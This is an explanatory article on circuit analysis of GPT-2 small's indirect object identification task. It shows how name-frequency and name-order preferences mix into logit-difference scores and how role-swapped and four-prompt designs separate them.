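# How Token Preferences Distort Behavioral Scores in Circuit Analysis

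## Circuits, the indirect object task and the scores used to measure it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Circuit analysis is one of their main methods. A researcher picks a behavior that a language model shows reliably, searches for the small set of components that produces it, called a circuit, and tries to state what each component contributes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit more exactly, as a subgraph responsible for some behavior, in a graph of the model whose nodes are pieces of the computation and whose edges are the connections between them.

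To test whether a component matters for a behavior, researchers disable or alter it and measure how much a score for the behavior changes. If part of that score reflects something else, such as one name being more common than another, they may conclude that the component does something it does not. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from one task, indirect object identification, in one model, GPT-2 small.

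### Tokens, heads and logits

GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. Like other language models, it processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A leading space is part of the token, so "John" at the start of a text and "John" after a space are different tokens. Some names are a single token and others are several.

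The model first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next as a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each token position has its own stream.

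GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, and copies in a transformed, weighted mixture of the information at those positions. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Heads in the same layer operate independently and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to talk about a single head's contribution.

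After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(logit of the token) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over the whole vocabulary

### The task and the proposed algorithm

The natural next word in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO), the person who receives something, and her name is the correct answer. John is the subject (S), and his name serves as the wrong answer. S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of his name.

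Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 templates, which they filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words, all one token long. Each template has two versions, named for the order in which the correct answer (A) and the wrong one (B) appear in the completed sentence. The example above is the ABBA version, with the IO first. The BABA version, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", has the IO second, but the correct answer is still "Mary".

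They chose the task partly because a short procedure solves it:

1. Find all the names in the text (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The procedure does not depend on which names are used or which comes first, so it works the same way for Mary and John as for Sid and Amy.

Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out these steps, and sorted them into seven types:

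- Previous Token Heads copy information about the subject onto the token right after S1.
- Duplicate Token Heads attend from S2 back to S1 and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
- Induction Heads produce the same signal by another route, using what the Previous Token Heads wrote.
- S-Inhibition Heads bring that signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from the subject.
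- Name Mover Heads attend from the end of the prompt to the IO and raise the logit of the name they attend to.
- Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying if a researcher disables the Name Mover Heads.

The evidence for the Name Mover Heads is fairly direct. On average, they placed 0.59 of their attention on the IO. Wang and colleagues also simulated each of these heads attending fully to a single name, and that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was less than 20%. The Backup heads were a surprise, because disabling all the Name Mover Heads lowered the task score by only 5%.

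The task has since become a standard test for circuit discovery. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call it the most widely used one, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses it to check whether search methods find the right heads. Later work has challenged the idea that the model has a single circuit for the task. Chen and colleagues found two sets of connections in GPT-2 that both solve it perfectly and overlap by only 4.1%, and Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that the circuit depends heavily on the order of the names. The 26-head circuit is best read as the first detailed account of how GPT-2 small does the task, and other accounts are possible.

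### Four ways to score an answer

A single prompt is enough to show how the common scores work. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that researchers use to inspect language models, runs GPT-2 small on a BABA prompt that opens with "After John and Mary went to the store" and closes with "John gave a bottle of milk to". These are the four highest-scoring next tokens:

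| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18.09 | 70.07% |
| the | 15.38 | 4.67% |
| John | 15.35 | 4.54% |
| them | 15.25 | 4.11% |

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the chosen wrong answer, here 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74. A positive value means the model ranks the IO above S. Exponentiating the difference gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Here e^2.74 is about 15, so the model assigns "Mary" about 15 times the probability of "John".

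Two-way accuracy is the share of prompts on which the IO has a higher logit than S. Other tokens in the vocabulary don't affect it. Greedy accuracy, which is stricter, is the share of prompts on which the model generates the IO when it always picks its top-scoring token. IO probability is the softmax probability of the IO, averaged over prompts.

All four scores look good on the milk prompt, but they can give different impressions over many prompts. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 examples and reported a mean logit difference of 3.56, with the IO above S in 99.3% of cases and a mean IO probability of 49%. That mean logit difference corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the IO. If the IO has 49% of the probability at those odds, S has a little over 1%, and roughly half goes to other words.

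Greedy accuracy is lower because the IO has to outscore those other words as well as S. On any given prompt set, greedy accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of prompts where the IO outranks S. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let GPT-2 small generate a continuation for 300 prompts and counted a success only if the first word was the IO. The model succeeded on 239 (79.7%). Their prompts differed from those of Wang and colleagues, using only 29 names and four sentence forms, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap from 99.3%.

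*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favors the logit difference for locating components. The residual stream is a sum, so a component whose output favors Mary over John adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference whatever the other components do. By contrast, the paper estimates that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when a component pushes a prompt over the threshold.

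Recent work has mostly kept to comparing the two names. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses the logit of the IO minus the logit of the subject, on paired ABBA and BABA prompts. Chen and colleagues use two-way accuracy. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) in effect do the same in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They copy the outputs of heads from one prompt into another and count a success when the model then favors the name that the first prompt calls for.

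### What the logit difference cancels

Adding the same constant c to every logit changes nothing about the model's predictions. Softmax multiplies both its numerator and its denominator by e^c, and the probabilities stay as they were. The constant also disappears from the logit difference:

(logit of IO + c) − (logit of S + c) = logit of IO − logit of S

A single logit such as 18.09 therefore has no meaning on its own, while the gap of 2.74 does.

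The subtraction also cancels most of what determines whether a name comes next at all. If a component raised the logit of "the" by 3 on the milk prompt, from 15.38 to 18.38, the model would generate "the" and the prompt would count as a failure under greedy accuracy. The probability of "Mary" would fall from 70% to about 37%, but the logit difference would still be 2.74. A component that raises every name's logit equally doesn't change the logit difference either. Researchers usually want this, since the proposed algorithm describes how the model chooses between names, not how it determines that the sentence needs one.

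The cancellation is only approximate in a real model. A component that promotes names in general may promote some more than others. The model also divides the residual stream by its overall size before converting it to logits, so a large output unrelated to either name can still widen or narrow the gap between their logits.

A preference for one of the two names does not cancel, because it sits on one side of the subtraction only. On the milk prompt one can write

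logit of Mary − logit of John = (effect of their roles in the sentence) + (preference for Mary over John regardless of role)

and the logit difference reports the sum. The second term is not hypothetical. TransformerLens notes that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small's final normalization step raises the logit of "John", the more frequent name, by about 1 relative to "Mary". The bias is the same whatever the prompt. It counts against the model when Mary is the correct answer and in its favor when John is, and in neither case does it have anything to do with finding a repeated name.

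### Patching and ablation

Activation patching means copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. It usually involves a clean prompt, which shows the behavior, and a corrupted prompt, which matches it except for the information under study. In the store example, the corrupted prompt might end in "Mary gave a drink to", so that John becomes the correct answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other, replaces a chosen activation (say, the output of one head) with the saved one, and measures the score. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying from clean to corrupted tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary. If two heads do the same job, each may be sufficient without being necessary.

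Wang and colleagues applied this to the S-Inhibition Heads, taking their outputs from prompts in which the IO and the subject had swapped roles and inserting them into runs on the original prompts. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored the subject almost as strongly as it had favored the IO. Reversing only the information about S1's position brought the score to −0.99, and reversing only the information about which name is the subject brought it to 1.77. The heads evidently carry both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect on the score.

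Mean ablation disables a component by replacing its activation with an average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps whatever is constant across the set and loses whatever varies. For example, if a head always outputs some name, its averaged output still indicates a name, but not which one. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from the simpler method of setting activations to zero, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the usual average level. To test their circuit on its own, they mean-ablated all the attention heads outside it and left the MLPs running. They averaged separately for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

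The reference set determines what the ablation removes. In every prompt of the task one name occurs twice, so an average over those prompts would preserve the information that a name repeats, which the circuit is supposed to compute itself. Wang and colleagues avoided this with ABC prompts, which have the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". In these prompts, no single person is the obvious recipient. When averages from ABC prompts replaced the outputs of the other heads, the circuit's score came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. This measures faithfulness, or how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's score.

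But recovering 87% of the score does not necessarily mean recovering 87% of the algorithm. The three steps are the same in every prompt, yet the score varies widely. Logit differences measured with TransformerLens on eight short prompts ranged from 1.72 to 5.77 and averaged 3.552, close to the 3.56 for the full set. The heads may have a stronger effect on some prompts than on others, or the model may favor certain names, or the name in a certain position, regardless of their roles. The average alone therefore does not show how much of the 3.56 comes from finding the repeated name and discarding it.

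## What a role swap separates and what it leaves mixed

If a model prefers "Sid" to "Dan" regardless of the prompt, its score goes up on prompts where Sid is the correct answer and down by the same amount on prompts where Dan is. Averaging the scores from a prompt and its role-reversed version cancels this preference. A single swap can't show whether the gap between the two runs comes from the names or from their order in the sentence. Some kinds of swap also leave an order preference in the average.

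### Splitting the preference into four parts

Take two particular names, such as John and Mary, and call them A and B. These labels stay with the names whatever the prompt, unlike the letters in ABBA and BABA, where A always stands for the correct answer. The model's preference between the two names is

D = logit(A) − logit(B)

Let r be +1 if A is the IO and −1 if B is. Let o be +1 if A comes first in the prompt and −1 if B does. One sentence frame then gives four prompts, and their four values of D always fit the formula

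D = n + a·r + p·o + i·r·o

- n is the name preference. It is positive if the model leans toward A on average over all four prompts.
- a is the role effect. It is positive if the model leans toward whichever name is the IO.
- p is the order preference. It is positive if the model leans toward the name that comes first and negative if it leans toward the second.
- i is the interaction, which covers whatever remains. If the role effect is larger when John comes first than when Mary does, the difference goes here.

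The usual score, the logit difference, equals D when A is the IO and −D when B is. In other words, the score is r·D. Since r² = 1, multiplying out gives

score = a + n·r + p·r·o + i·o

Only a has the same sign in every prompt. A preference for A helps when A is the answer and hurts when B is. The product r·o is +1 whenever the IO comes first, so a preference for the first name helps on ABBA prompts and hurts on BABA prompts. If a is larger than |n| + |p| + |i|, the model ranks the right name higher in all four prompts, so accuracy is 100% whether or not the other terms are zero.

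### What one swap can tell

The simplest swap changes only the repeated name. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" calls for "John", and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" calls for "Mary". With John as A, the two scores are

score with John as IO = a + n + p + i

score with Mary as IO = a − n − p + i

Half their sum is a + i, and half their difference is n + p. The average therefore excludes both the name preference and the order preference, but it measures the role effect in one order only. The difference can't separate the two preferences, because John comes first in both prompts and a preference for John has the same effect as a preference for the first name. Statisticians call this confounding. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as losing the ability to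 estimate some effects separately.

Researchers also use two other changes, each of which mixes different terms. The table starts from a prompt in which A is the IO and comes first. Some of the signs differ for other starting prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Half the sum of the scores | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Change the repeated name, keep the order | a + i | n + p |
| Exchange the two names everywhere | a + p | n + i |
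| Reverse the first two names, keep the repeated one | a + n | p + i |

Exchanging the names everywhere is the swap that leaves the order preference in the average, because an IO that came first before the exchange still comes first afterward. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, built 300 pairs of prompts this way to study how later heads in GPT-2 small respond when two Name Mover Heads change. They split a head's activations on each pair into a midpoint, which holds what the two prompts share, and a contrast, which holds what differs between them. If D is split the same way, the midpoint is n + i and half the contrast is a + p. Within a single template, the contrast therefore mixes the role effect with any order preference. Separating them requires templates with the names in the other order as well.

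Adding more names doesn't separate the mixed terms. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a blog post, describes running GPT-2 small on all 9 million prompts that can be made from the original BABA templates, names, places and objects. Every pair of names appears in both roles, but the IO always comes second, so for each pair half the sum is still a − p and half the difference is still n − i. A model with no role effect would get all 9 million prompts right if it always picked the second of the two names.

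### The eight TransformerLens scores

The TransformerLens demo uses four pairs of names and changes only the repeated name within each pair, so its eight scores are an example of the first kind of swap. In the half-differences below, A is the first name in each pair, so a negative number means the model favors the second.

| Names, in order | First name is IO | Second name is IO | Half-sum (a + i) | Half-difference (n + p) |
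|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary | 3.202 | 3.337 | 3.27 | −0.07 |
| Tom, James | 2.709 | 3.797 | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Dan, Sid | 1.720 | 5.281 | 3.50 | −1.78 |
| Martin, Amy | 2.601 | 5.767 | 4.18 | −1.58 |
| Mean | 2.558 | 4.546 | 3.552 | −0.99 |

The half-sums are fairly steady, from 3.25 to 4.18, while the individual scores run from 1.72 to 5.77. Most of the spread on these prompts therefore comes from preferences that, on average, don't depend on which name is the IO. Dan and Sid show how large the effect can be. The model gives "Dan" about 6 times the probability of "Sid" when Dan is the answer, and gives "Sid" almost 200 times the probability of "Dan" when Sid is. Half the sum of the two scores is 3.50, close to the overall mean. Half the difference is 1.78, which could reflect a preference for Sid or for the second name. The swap can't separate the two because Sid is always second.

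Two more prompts, starting with "When Sid and Dan went to the shops", would distinguish the explanations for this pair, but the demo has no prompts in this order. Suppose the interaction is zero. If the 1.78 is purely a name preference, the score will still be 1.72 when Dan is the answer and 5.28 when Sid is. If it is purely an order preference, the scores will be reversed, with 5.28 for Dan and 1.72 for Sid.

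The other pairs suggest an order preference, because all four lean toward the second name and the two columns differ by about 2 on average. But four pairs are too few to settle the question. If only name preferences mattered and the order within each pair were arbitrary, all four would lean the same way one time in eight. The leanings also range from 0.07 to 1.78, so an order preference of fixed size can't explain them all. The prompts differ in their places and objects too, and the order preference may depend on the wording.

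The John and Mary pair contains at least one preference, even though its two scores are nearly equal. The bias in the final normalization step adds about 1 to D in favor of John on both prompts. Since the half-difference is −0.07, something else in the model must contribute about 1.07 toward Mary or toward the second name. If the order preference for this pair were −0.99, the average across the four pairs, John's name preference would be 0.93, close to the bias. That may be a coincidence, but it shows how two sizable preferences can nearly cancel and leave the scores almost equal.

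TransformerLens notes that giving each prompt twice, with the names' roles swapped, controls for John being the more frequent name. This is true of the mean of 3.552, where n and p both cancel, but not of the individual scores or of an analysis that uses only prompts where the second name is the answer.

### Four prompts recover all four terms

A 2 × 2 design uses both orders and both roles. The values below are invented for illustration. They assume n = 1, a = 3, p = −1 and i = 0.2, with John as A.

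| Label | Prompt | IO | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John, first | n + a + p + i = 3.2 | 3.2 |
| D₂ | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary, second | n − a + p − i = −3.2 | 3.2 |
| D₃ | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John, second | n + a − p − i = 4.8 | 4.8 |
| D₄ | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary, first | n − a − p + i = −0.8 | 0.8 |

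Each term is a sum of the four values with the appropriate signs, divided by four:

n = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄) ÷ 4 = 1

a = (D₁ − D₂ + D₃ − D₄) ÷ 4 = 3

p = (D₁ + D₂ − D₃ − D₄) ÷ 4 = −1

i = (D₁ − D₂ − D₃ + D₄) ÷ 4 = 0.2

The role effect is the mean of the four scores. In the order used for D₁ and D₂, a preference of 1 for John and a preference of 1 for the second name cancel, so both scores are 3.2. A researcher who ran only those two might conclude that the model has no preference between the names. In the other order the two preferences add up, and the scores are 4.8 and 0.8.

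The four terms describe a pattern in the scores, and different causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has no standing preference between Dan and Sid, but its Name Mover Heads add 2 to Dan's logit when Dan is the IO and 5 to Sid's when Sid is. With Dan as A, D is 2 when Dan is the IO and −5 when Sid is, which gives a = 3.5 and n = −1.5. The name preference is real in the sense that the model does better with Sid, but it comes from unequal copying, not from a token prior.

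The order preference has the same ambiguity. A circuit that works better when the IO comes second gives the same four numbers as a constant preference for the second name. The circuit in GPT-2 small may work this way. Franco and colleagues traced the signals that reach one Name Mover Head and found them markedly different in the two orders. On BABA prompts, several earlier heads mark the IO with a feature that another language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". On ABBA prompts, where the IO is not second, the head receives more general cues about sentence structure. Such automatic labels are suggestive at best, but if the account is right, a single positive a averages over two mechanisms, and p partly measures how much stronger one is than the other.

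### Switched pairs in CxMP

The same design problem comes up outside circuit analysis. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether language models understand who does what in a sentence, using about 43,000 items across nine grammatical constructions. In one item, the model reads "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" and then a statement that the one who provided the receipt is Gianna, or that it is Nancy. The model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the version with Gianna. A switched version exchanges the names, so Nancy leaves Gianna with the receipt and "Nancy" is the right answer.

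Oba and Sugawara describe models that still choose "Gianna" in the switched version. These models get the original right and the switch wrong, so anyone who tested only the original would credit them with understanding the sentence. Switching doesn't catch a model that always picks the first name, because the giver comes first in both versions. The benchmark therefore also includes a question about who received the receipt, which changes the role without changing the order of the names. Combining the two sentences with the two questions gives the full four-prompt design.

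Oba and Sugawara measure two biases, using accuracy rather than logits. The first compares the original and switched versions, which corresponds to n + i in the algebra above. The second compares the "provided" and "received" variants after averaging over the switch, which corresponds to p. They found that both biases start low, rise and then shrink as the language model OLMo-2 trains. They interpret this as a shift from guessing to shallow shortcuts and then to more accurate judgments.

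The gap between original and switched versions was clearest for common nouns such as "student" and "teacher". A model that links teachers with teaching does well on sentences where the teacher teaches and badly on sentences where the student teaches. In the four-term formula, this shows up as an interaction, because the model favors "teacher" as the answer to one question and "student" as the answer to the other. For personal names, the gap may understate the problem because it compares average accuracy on the original items with average accuracy on the switched ones. If favored names are in the first slot as often as in the second, the two averages are equal even when the model's answers depend entirely on the names.

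### From a high score to an algorithm

The step from "GPT-2 small scores well" to "GPT-2 small finds the repeated name and discards it" rests on several premises:

1. The model gives the IO a higher logit than S, by about 3.5 on average.
2. It does so because of the roles, and would favor the other name if the two traded places.
3. The three-step algorithm picks the IO in all of these prompts.
4. No other plausible procedure does.

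The four-prompt design supports the second premise. A pure token prior gives the same D however the roles are assigned, so the role effect a and the term i are both zero, and the scores for the two roles are equal and opposite. A pure order preference also makes a zero. A clearly positive a therefore shows that neither preference alone explains the results, although both may still contribute to individual scores.

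The third premise is true by construction. The fourth is false, and the original study contains a counterexample. Wang and colleagues say the three-step algorithm "suffices" for the task, but their introduction gives a different rule, "predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause". The first requires counting names, and the second requires some grammar. A third possible rule is to pick the name that didn't come up most recently. All three give the same answer on every standard prompt, in both orders and both roles, so they all produce a positive a. Repeating the experiment with more names would not distinguish them.

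Prompts on which the rules disagree can tell them apart. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that repeats the IO. In one example, "Mary had a good day" comes between the sentence about the trip to the store and the one in which John gives away the milk. Both names are now repeated, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer, while the grammatical and recency rules still give "Mary". The model's mean score fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it ranked S above the IO on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the score rose slightly to 3.64, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the drop. A model that only discarded repeated names should have had no role-based preference left, and one that only followed grammar or recency should have kept its full score. GPT-2 small kept about a third of its score, so none of the three rules describes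 it completely.

Their case for the circuit doesn't depend on the score alone, since they also intervened on the heads. Their patching of the S-Inhibition Heads suggests a somewhat different discarding step, in which the model avoids a place in the sentence more than a particular name. They found that the patched scores roughly fit a sum of two parts, one for S1's position and one for the subject's name:

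score ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is +1 for the original information and −1 for reversed information, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. With the original position and an unrelated name, for example, the score was 2.45, against a prediction of 2.31. Applying the four-prompt arithmetic to the conditions without unrelated names gives an interaction of only about −0.10, so the two kinds of information very nearly add. On ordinary prompts, avoiding the place where the repeated name first stood and avoiding the name itself lead to the same answer, and the score can't tell them apart.

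A model can detect a repeated name and use that information to choose the wrong person, so finding the information in its activations doesn't settle how the model uses it. *Detection Without Suppression* reports that task accuracy fell below chance during training and then recovered, in 15 training runs across two model families. During the dip, a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy from Pythia-160M's activations at S2 whether the name was a repeat, while task accuracy was 41%. The classifier also reached about 89% on a model with random weights, so the patching result is stronger evidence. Replacing S2 with a name that wasn't a repeat raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after the recovery. The repetition therefore pushed the model toward the subject at first and away from it later. In the terms used here, the role effect was probably negative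 before it became positive.

### When a preference is a confound

Whether a token prior is a confound depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a researcher added 1 to the logit of "John" on every prompt. Many scores would change, but the way the model finds the repeated name would not. For a claim about how the model finds that name, the extra 1 is a confound, and so is the similar bias that GPT-2 small already has. For a claim about why the model wrote "John" after one particular sentence, the bias is part of the explanation.

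The same applies to factual recall. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al.) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may infer the country from her Swedish-sounding name. A study of factual recall has to separate the two, because the inference gives the right answer without any recall. A study of how models infer where people come from would keep the inference, because it is the behavior being studied.

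Balancing prompts so that a failure tied to one name disappears from the mean can hide evidence against a general claim. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that the model doesn't do the task for the name Lisa. Someone who only wants to know how the circuit works on names it handles well can control for this failure. But the three-step algorithm treats all names alike, so the failure is evidence against the claim that GPT-2 small runs that algorithm on any pair of names.

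## Name frequency and tokenization

The name preference n covers everything that makes a model favor one name regardless of its role. Frequency is the part that researchers understand best. If a model had no information about a text, its best guess would be to give each token a probability equal to its share of the training text, known as its unigram frequency. The gap between two names would then be

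logit of John − logit of Mary = ln(frequency of John ÷ frequency of Mary)

John is two to three times as common as Mary, so the unigram gap between them would be between 0.7 and 1.1 logits. According to TransformerLens, the fixed bias in GPT-2 small's final normalization step favors John by about 1 logit, which multiplies its odds relative to Mary by about 2.7. For this pair, the bias alone accounts for roughly the whole unigram gap.

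### How frequency reaches the logits

The final normalization step rescales the residual stream and adds a learned vector b, which is the same for every prompt. The model then takes the dot product of the result with each token's output vector w, so every logit has two parts:

logit of a token = (rescaled stream) · w + b · w

The second part doesn't depend on the prompt, so anyone with the weights can compute it without running the model. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that in GPT-2 small it has a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. They also measured the KL divergence between the model's average predictions and the corpus frequencies, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Removing b raised it from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only from 0.14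 to 0.17 in GPT-2 Large and XL. The larger models match the corpus frequencies just as closely with the bias in place, so they must hold most of this information elsewhere.

Removing the bias wouldn't make GPT-2 small neutral between names. On the TransformerLens prompts with John and Mary, the bias nearly cancels an opposite preference, so without it the scores would be about 4.34 when Mary is the IO and 2.20 when John is.

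Another route is what Elhage and colleagues call the direct path, in which the current token's vector goes down the residual stream to the output without passing through any layer. This path has no access to earlier tokens, so it can only affect bigram statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Prompts for the indirect object task end in "to", so for a given pair of names, the direct path favors the same one by about the same amount, whichever is the indirect object. It therefore contributes to the name preference, although its contribution depends on how common "to John" and "to Mary" are and not only on the names themselves.

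In trained models, bigram statistics also depend heavily on the first MLP. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for small sets of parameters that could predict the next token from the current one alone, with the other searched parameters set to zero. In GPT-2 small, the log probabilities from the best set correlated at 0.979 with those of a true bigram model, compared with 0.624 for the full network. About 10 million parameters were enough at every model size they tried, and the largest share was in the first MLP. Their search always kept the token vectors and normalization parameters, so it doesn't show how much the direct path and the output bias contribute.

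Some neurons also shift the logits according to token frequency. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, mean-ablated neurons and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding fixed the part of the logits that follows log frequency. If the effect mostly disappeared, the neuron was working through frequency. They found such neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. One neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the corpus frequencies, apparently because the rest of the model predicts common tokens too often. Unlike the output bias, these neurons respond to the prompt, so the frequency part of a name preference may vary across prompts.

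Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, offer a simpler account that covers all of these components. They fitted a single direction in the output space along which tokens line up by log frequency. The model's final state has some component λ along this direction, and each logit is then approximately

logit of a token = λ × ln(frequency of the token) + (a part that depends on the context)

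At λ = 1, token frequency has its full effect. At λ = 0 it has none, and below 0 the model penalizes common tokens. In Llama models reading Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the text went on. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and it jumped back up when they spliced in a different article. In their view, a frequency neuron matters only insofar as it changes λ.

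They didn't test GPT-2, although Kobayashi and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small's output bias points along a frequency direction. Their measure of fit also gives the most weight to the most common tokens, such as commas and articles, so a good overall fit doesn't guarantee a good fit for names such as John and Mary.

If λ varies between prompts, swapping the names' roles no longer exactly cancels the effect of frequency. Suppose the full frequency gap between John and Mary is 1, and λ is 0.6 when John is the IO and 0.4 when Mary is. Frequency then adds 0.6 to one score and subtracts 0.4 from the other, which leaves 0.1 in the average. That is small compared with a score of 3.5, but it could matter for a component whose effect is about 0.1.

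Other models implement the preference differently. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen et al., 2025) examines dimensions of the last layer that take extreme values on most inputs. Pythia-12B has 36 of them out of 5,120. Setting these 36 to zero raised the number of different tokens the model predicted across the test set from 7,504 to 11,116 and lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. When only the 36 were kept, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the". Four other models behaved similarly, but in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B removing such dimensions barely changed accuracy. Deleting a known frequency component is therefore an unreliable control across models. A role swap doesn't require the researcher to know where the preference comes from.

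### Lisa and Katie

The blog post that ran GPT-2 small on all 9 million or so BABA prompts shows which name pairs the model gets wrong. The subject outscored the IO in 1.348% of cases, about 125,000 prompts. The rate was 0.044% for GPT-2 Medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 Large. In GPT-2 small, prompts with Lisa as the subject stood out:

| IO, with Lisa as the subject | Mean score | Standard deviation |
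|---|---|---|
| Katie | 0.018 | 1.19 |
| Alicia | 0.196 | 1.07 |
| Michelle | 0.206 | 0.94 |
| Samantha | 0.232 | 1.11 |
| Lindsay | 0.276 | 0.94 |
| All names except Katie | 1.817 | 1.35 |

The post overstates this when it says GPT-2 doesn't do the task for Lisa. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the model fails about half the time when the IO is Katie but only about 9% of the time across the other names. Lisa is the subject in about 1% of all prompts, so failures with Lisa as the subject would make up roughly one in fifteen of the total.

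One possible explanation for the poor score on prompts that pair "Lisa" with "Katie" is that the model assigns "Lisa" a higher logit in every context, perhaps because the name is more common. Another is that the two names are too similar for the model to separate. The logit difference depends on the difference between the names' output vectors, so if those vectors were nearly the same, the score would be close to zero whatever the rest of the model did. A third is that name and role interact, so that the model suppresses "Lisa" poorly when it is the subject but processes it normally when it is the indirect object.

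Reversing the roles would help to separate these explanations. The predictions below assume that an ordinary pair averages about 3.5.

| Explanation | Lisa is S, Katie is IO | Katie is S, Lisa is IO |
|---|---|---|
| Constant preference for Lisa | 0 | about 7 |
| Similar names | 0 | also near 0 |
| Trouble with Lisa as subject | 0 | about 3.5 |

Frequency is unlikely to fully explain the effect. A constant preference would have to be about 3.5 logits, which at λ = 1 would require Lisa to be about 33 times as common as Katie. If frequency were the main cause, the most common names should also make the worst subjects, but Lisa is less common than John. Similarity looks more plausible because the five worst partners are all women's names, though this is weak evidence. The post doesn't test any of these explanations, even though its 9 million prompts include every reversed pair.

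### Frequency, gender and age

Replacing John with Mary changes the gender of the name as well as its frequency, so a preference between them may not be a frequency effect. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of several such properties. They gave five chat models 30 sentences with a blank, such as one about someone who had just turned 45, and asked which of two names fit better. They drew the names from the 500 most popular in the United States in the 1980s and in the 2010s, and randomized the order of the two names. They then fitted a regression to the 300,000 answers. The table shows its coefficients in log-odds, the same scale as a logit difference, with averages over the five models.

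| Preference | Range over five models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First option over second | 0.91 to 3.09 | 1.83 |
| Female name over male | 0.25 to 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Older name over newer | −0.07 to 0.64 | 0.32 |
| More popular name over less popular | 0.03 to 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Name associated with White people | −0.06 to 0.19 | 0.08 |

Order had by far the largest effect. Popularity mattered less than gender and about as much as age, though this ranking depends partly on how the regression scales each property. The setup and results sections also list different Llama and Gemma models, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one model's numbers. Popularity was measured by how many babies received the name, which is only a proxy for its frequency in training text. Choosing a name for a sentence about a 45th birthday is also a different task from finding a recipient. Still, the results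 suggest that a preference between two names often has several causes, and a role swap measures only their sum.

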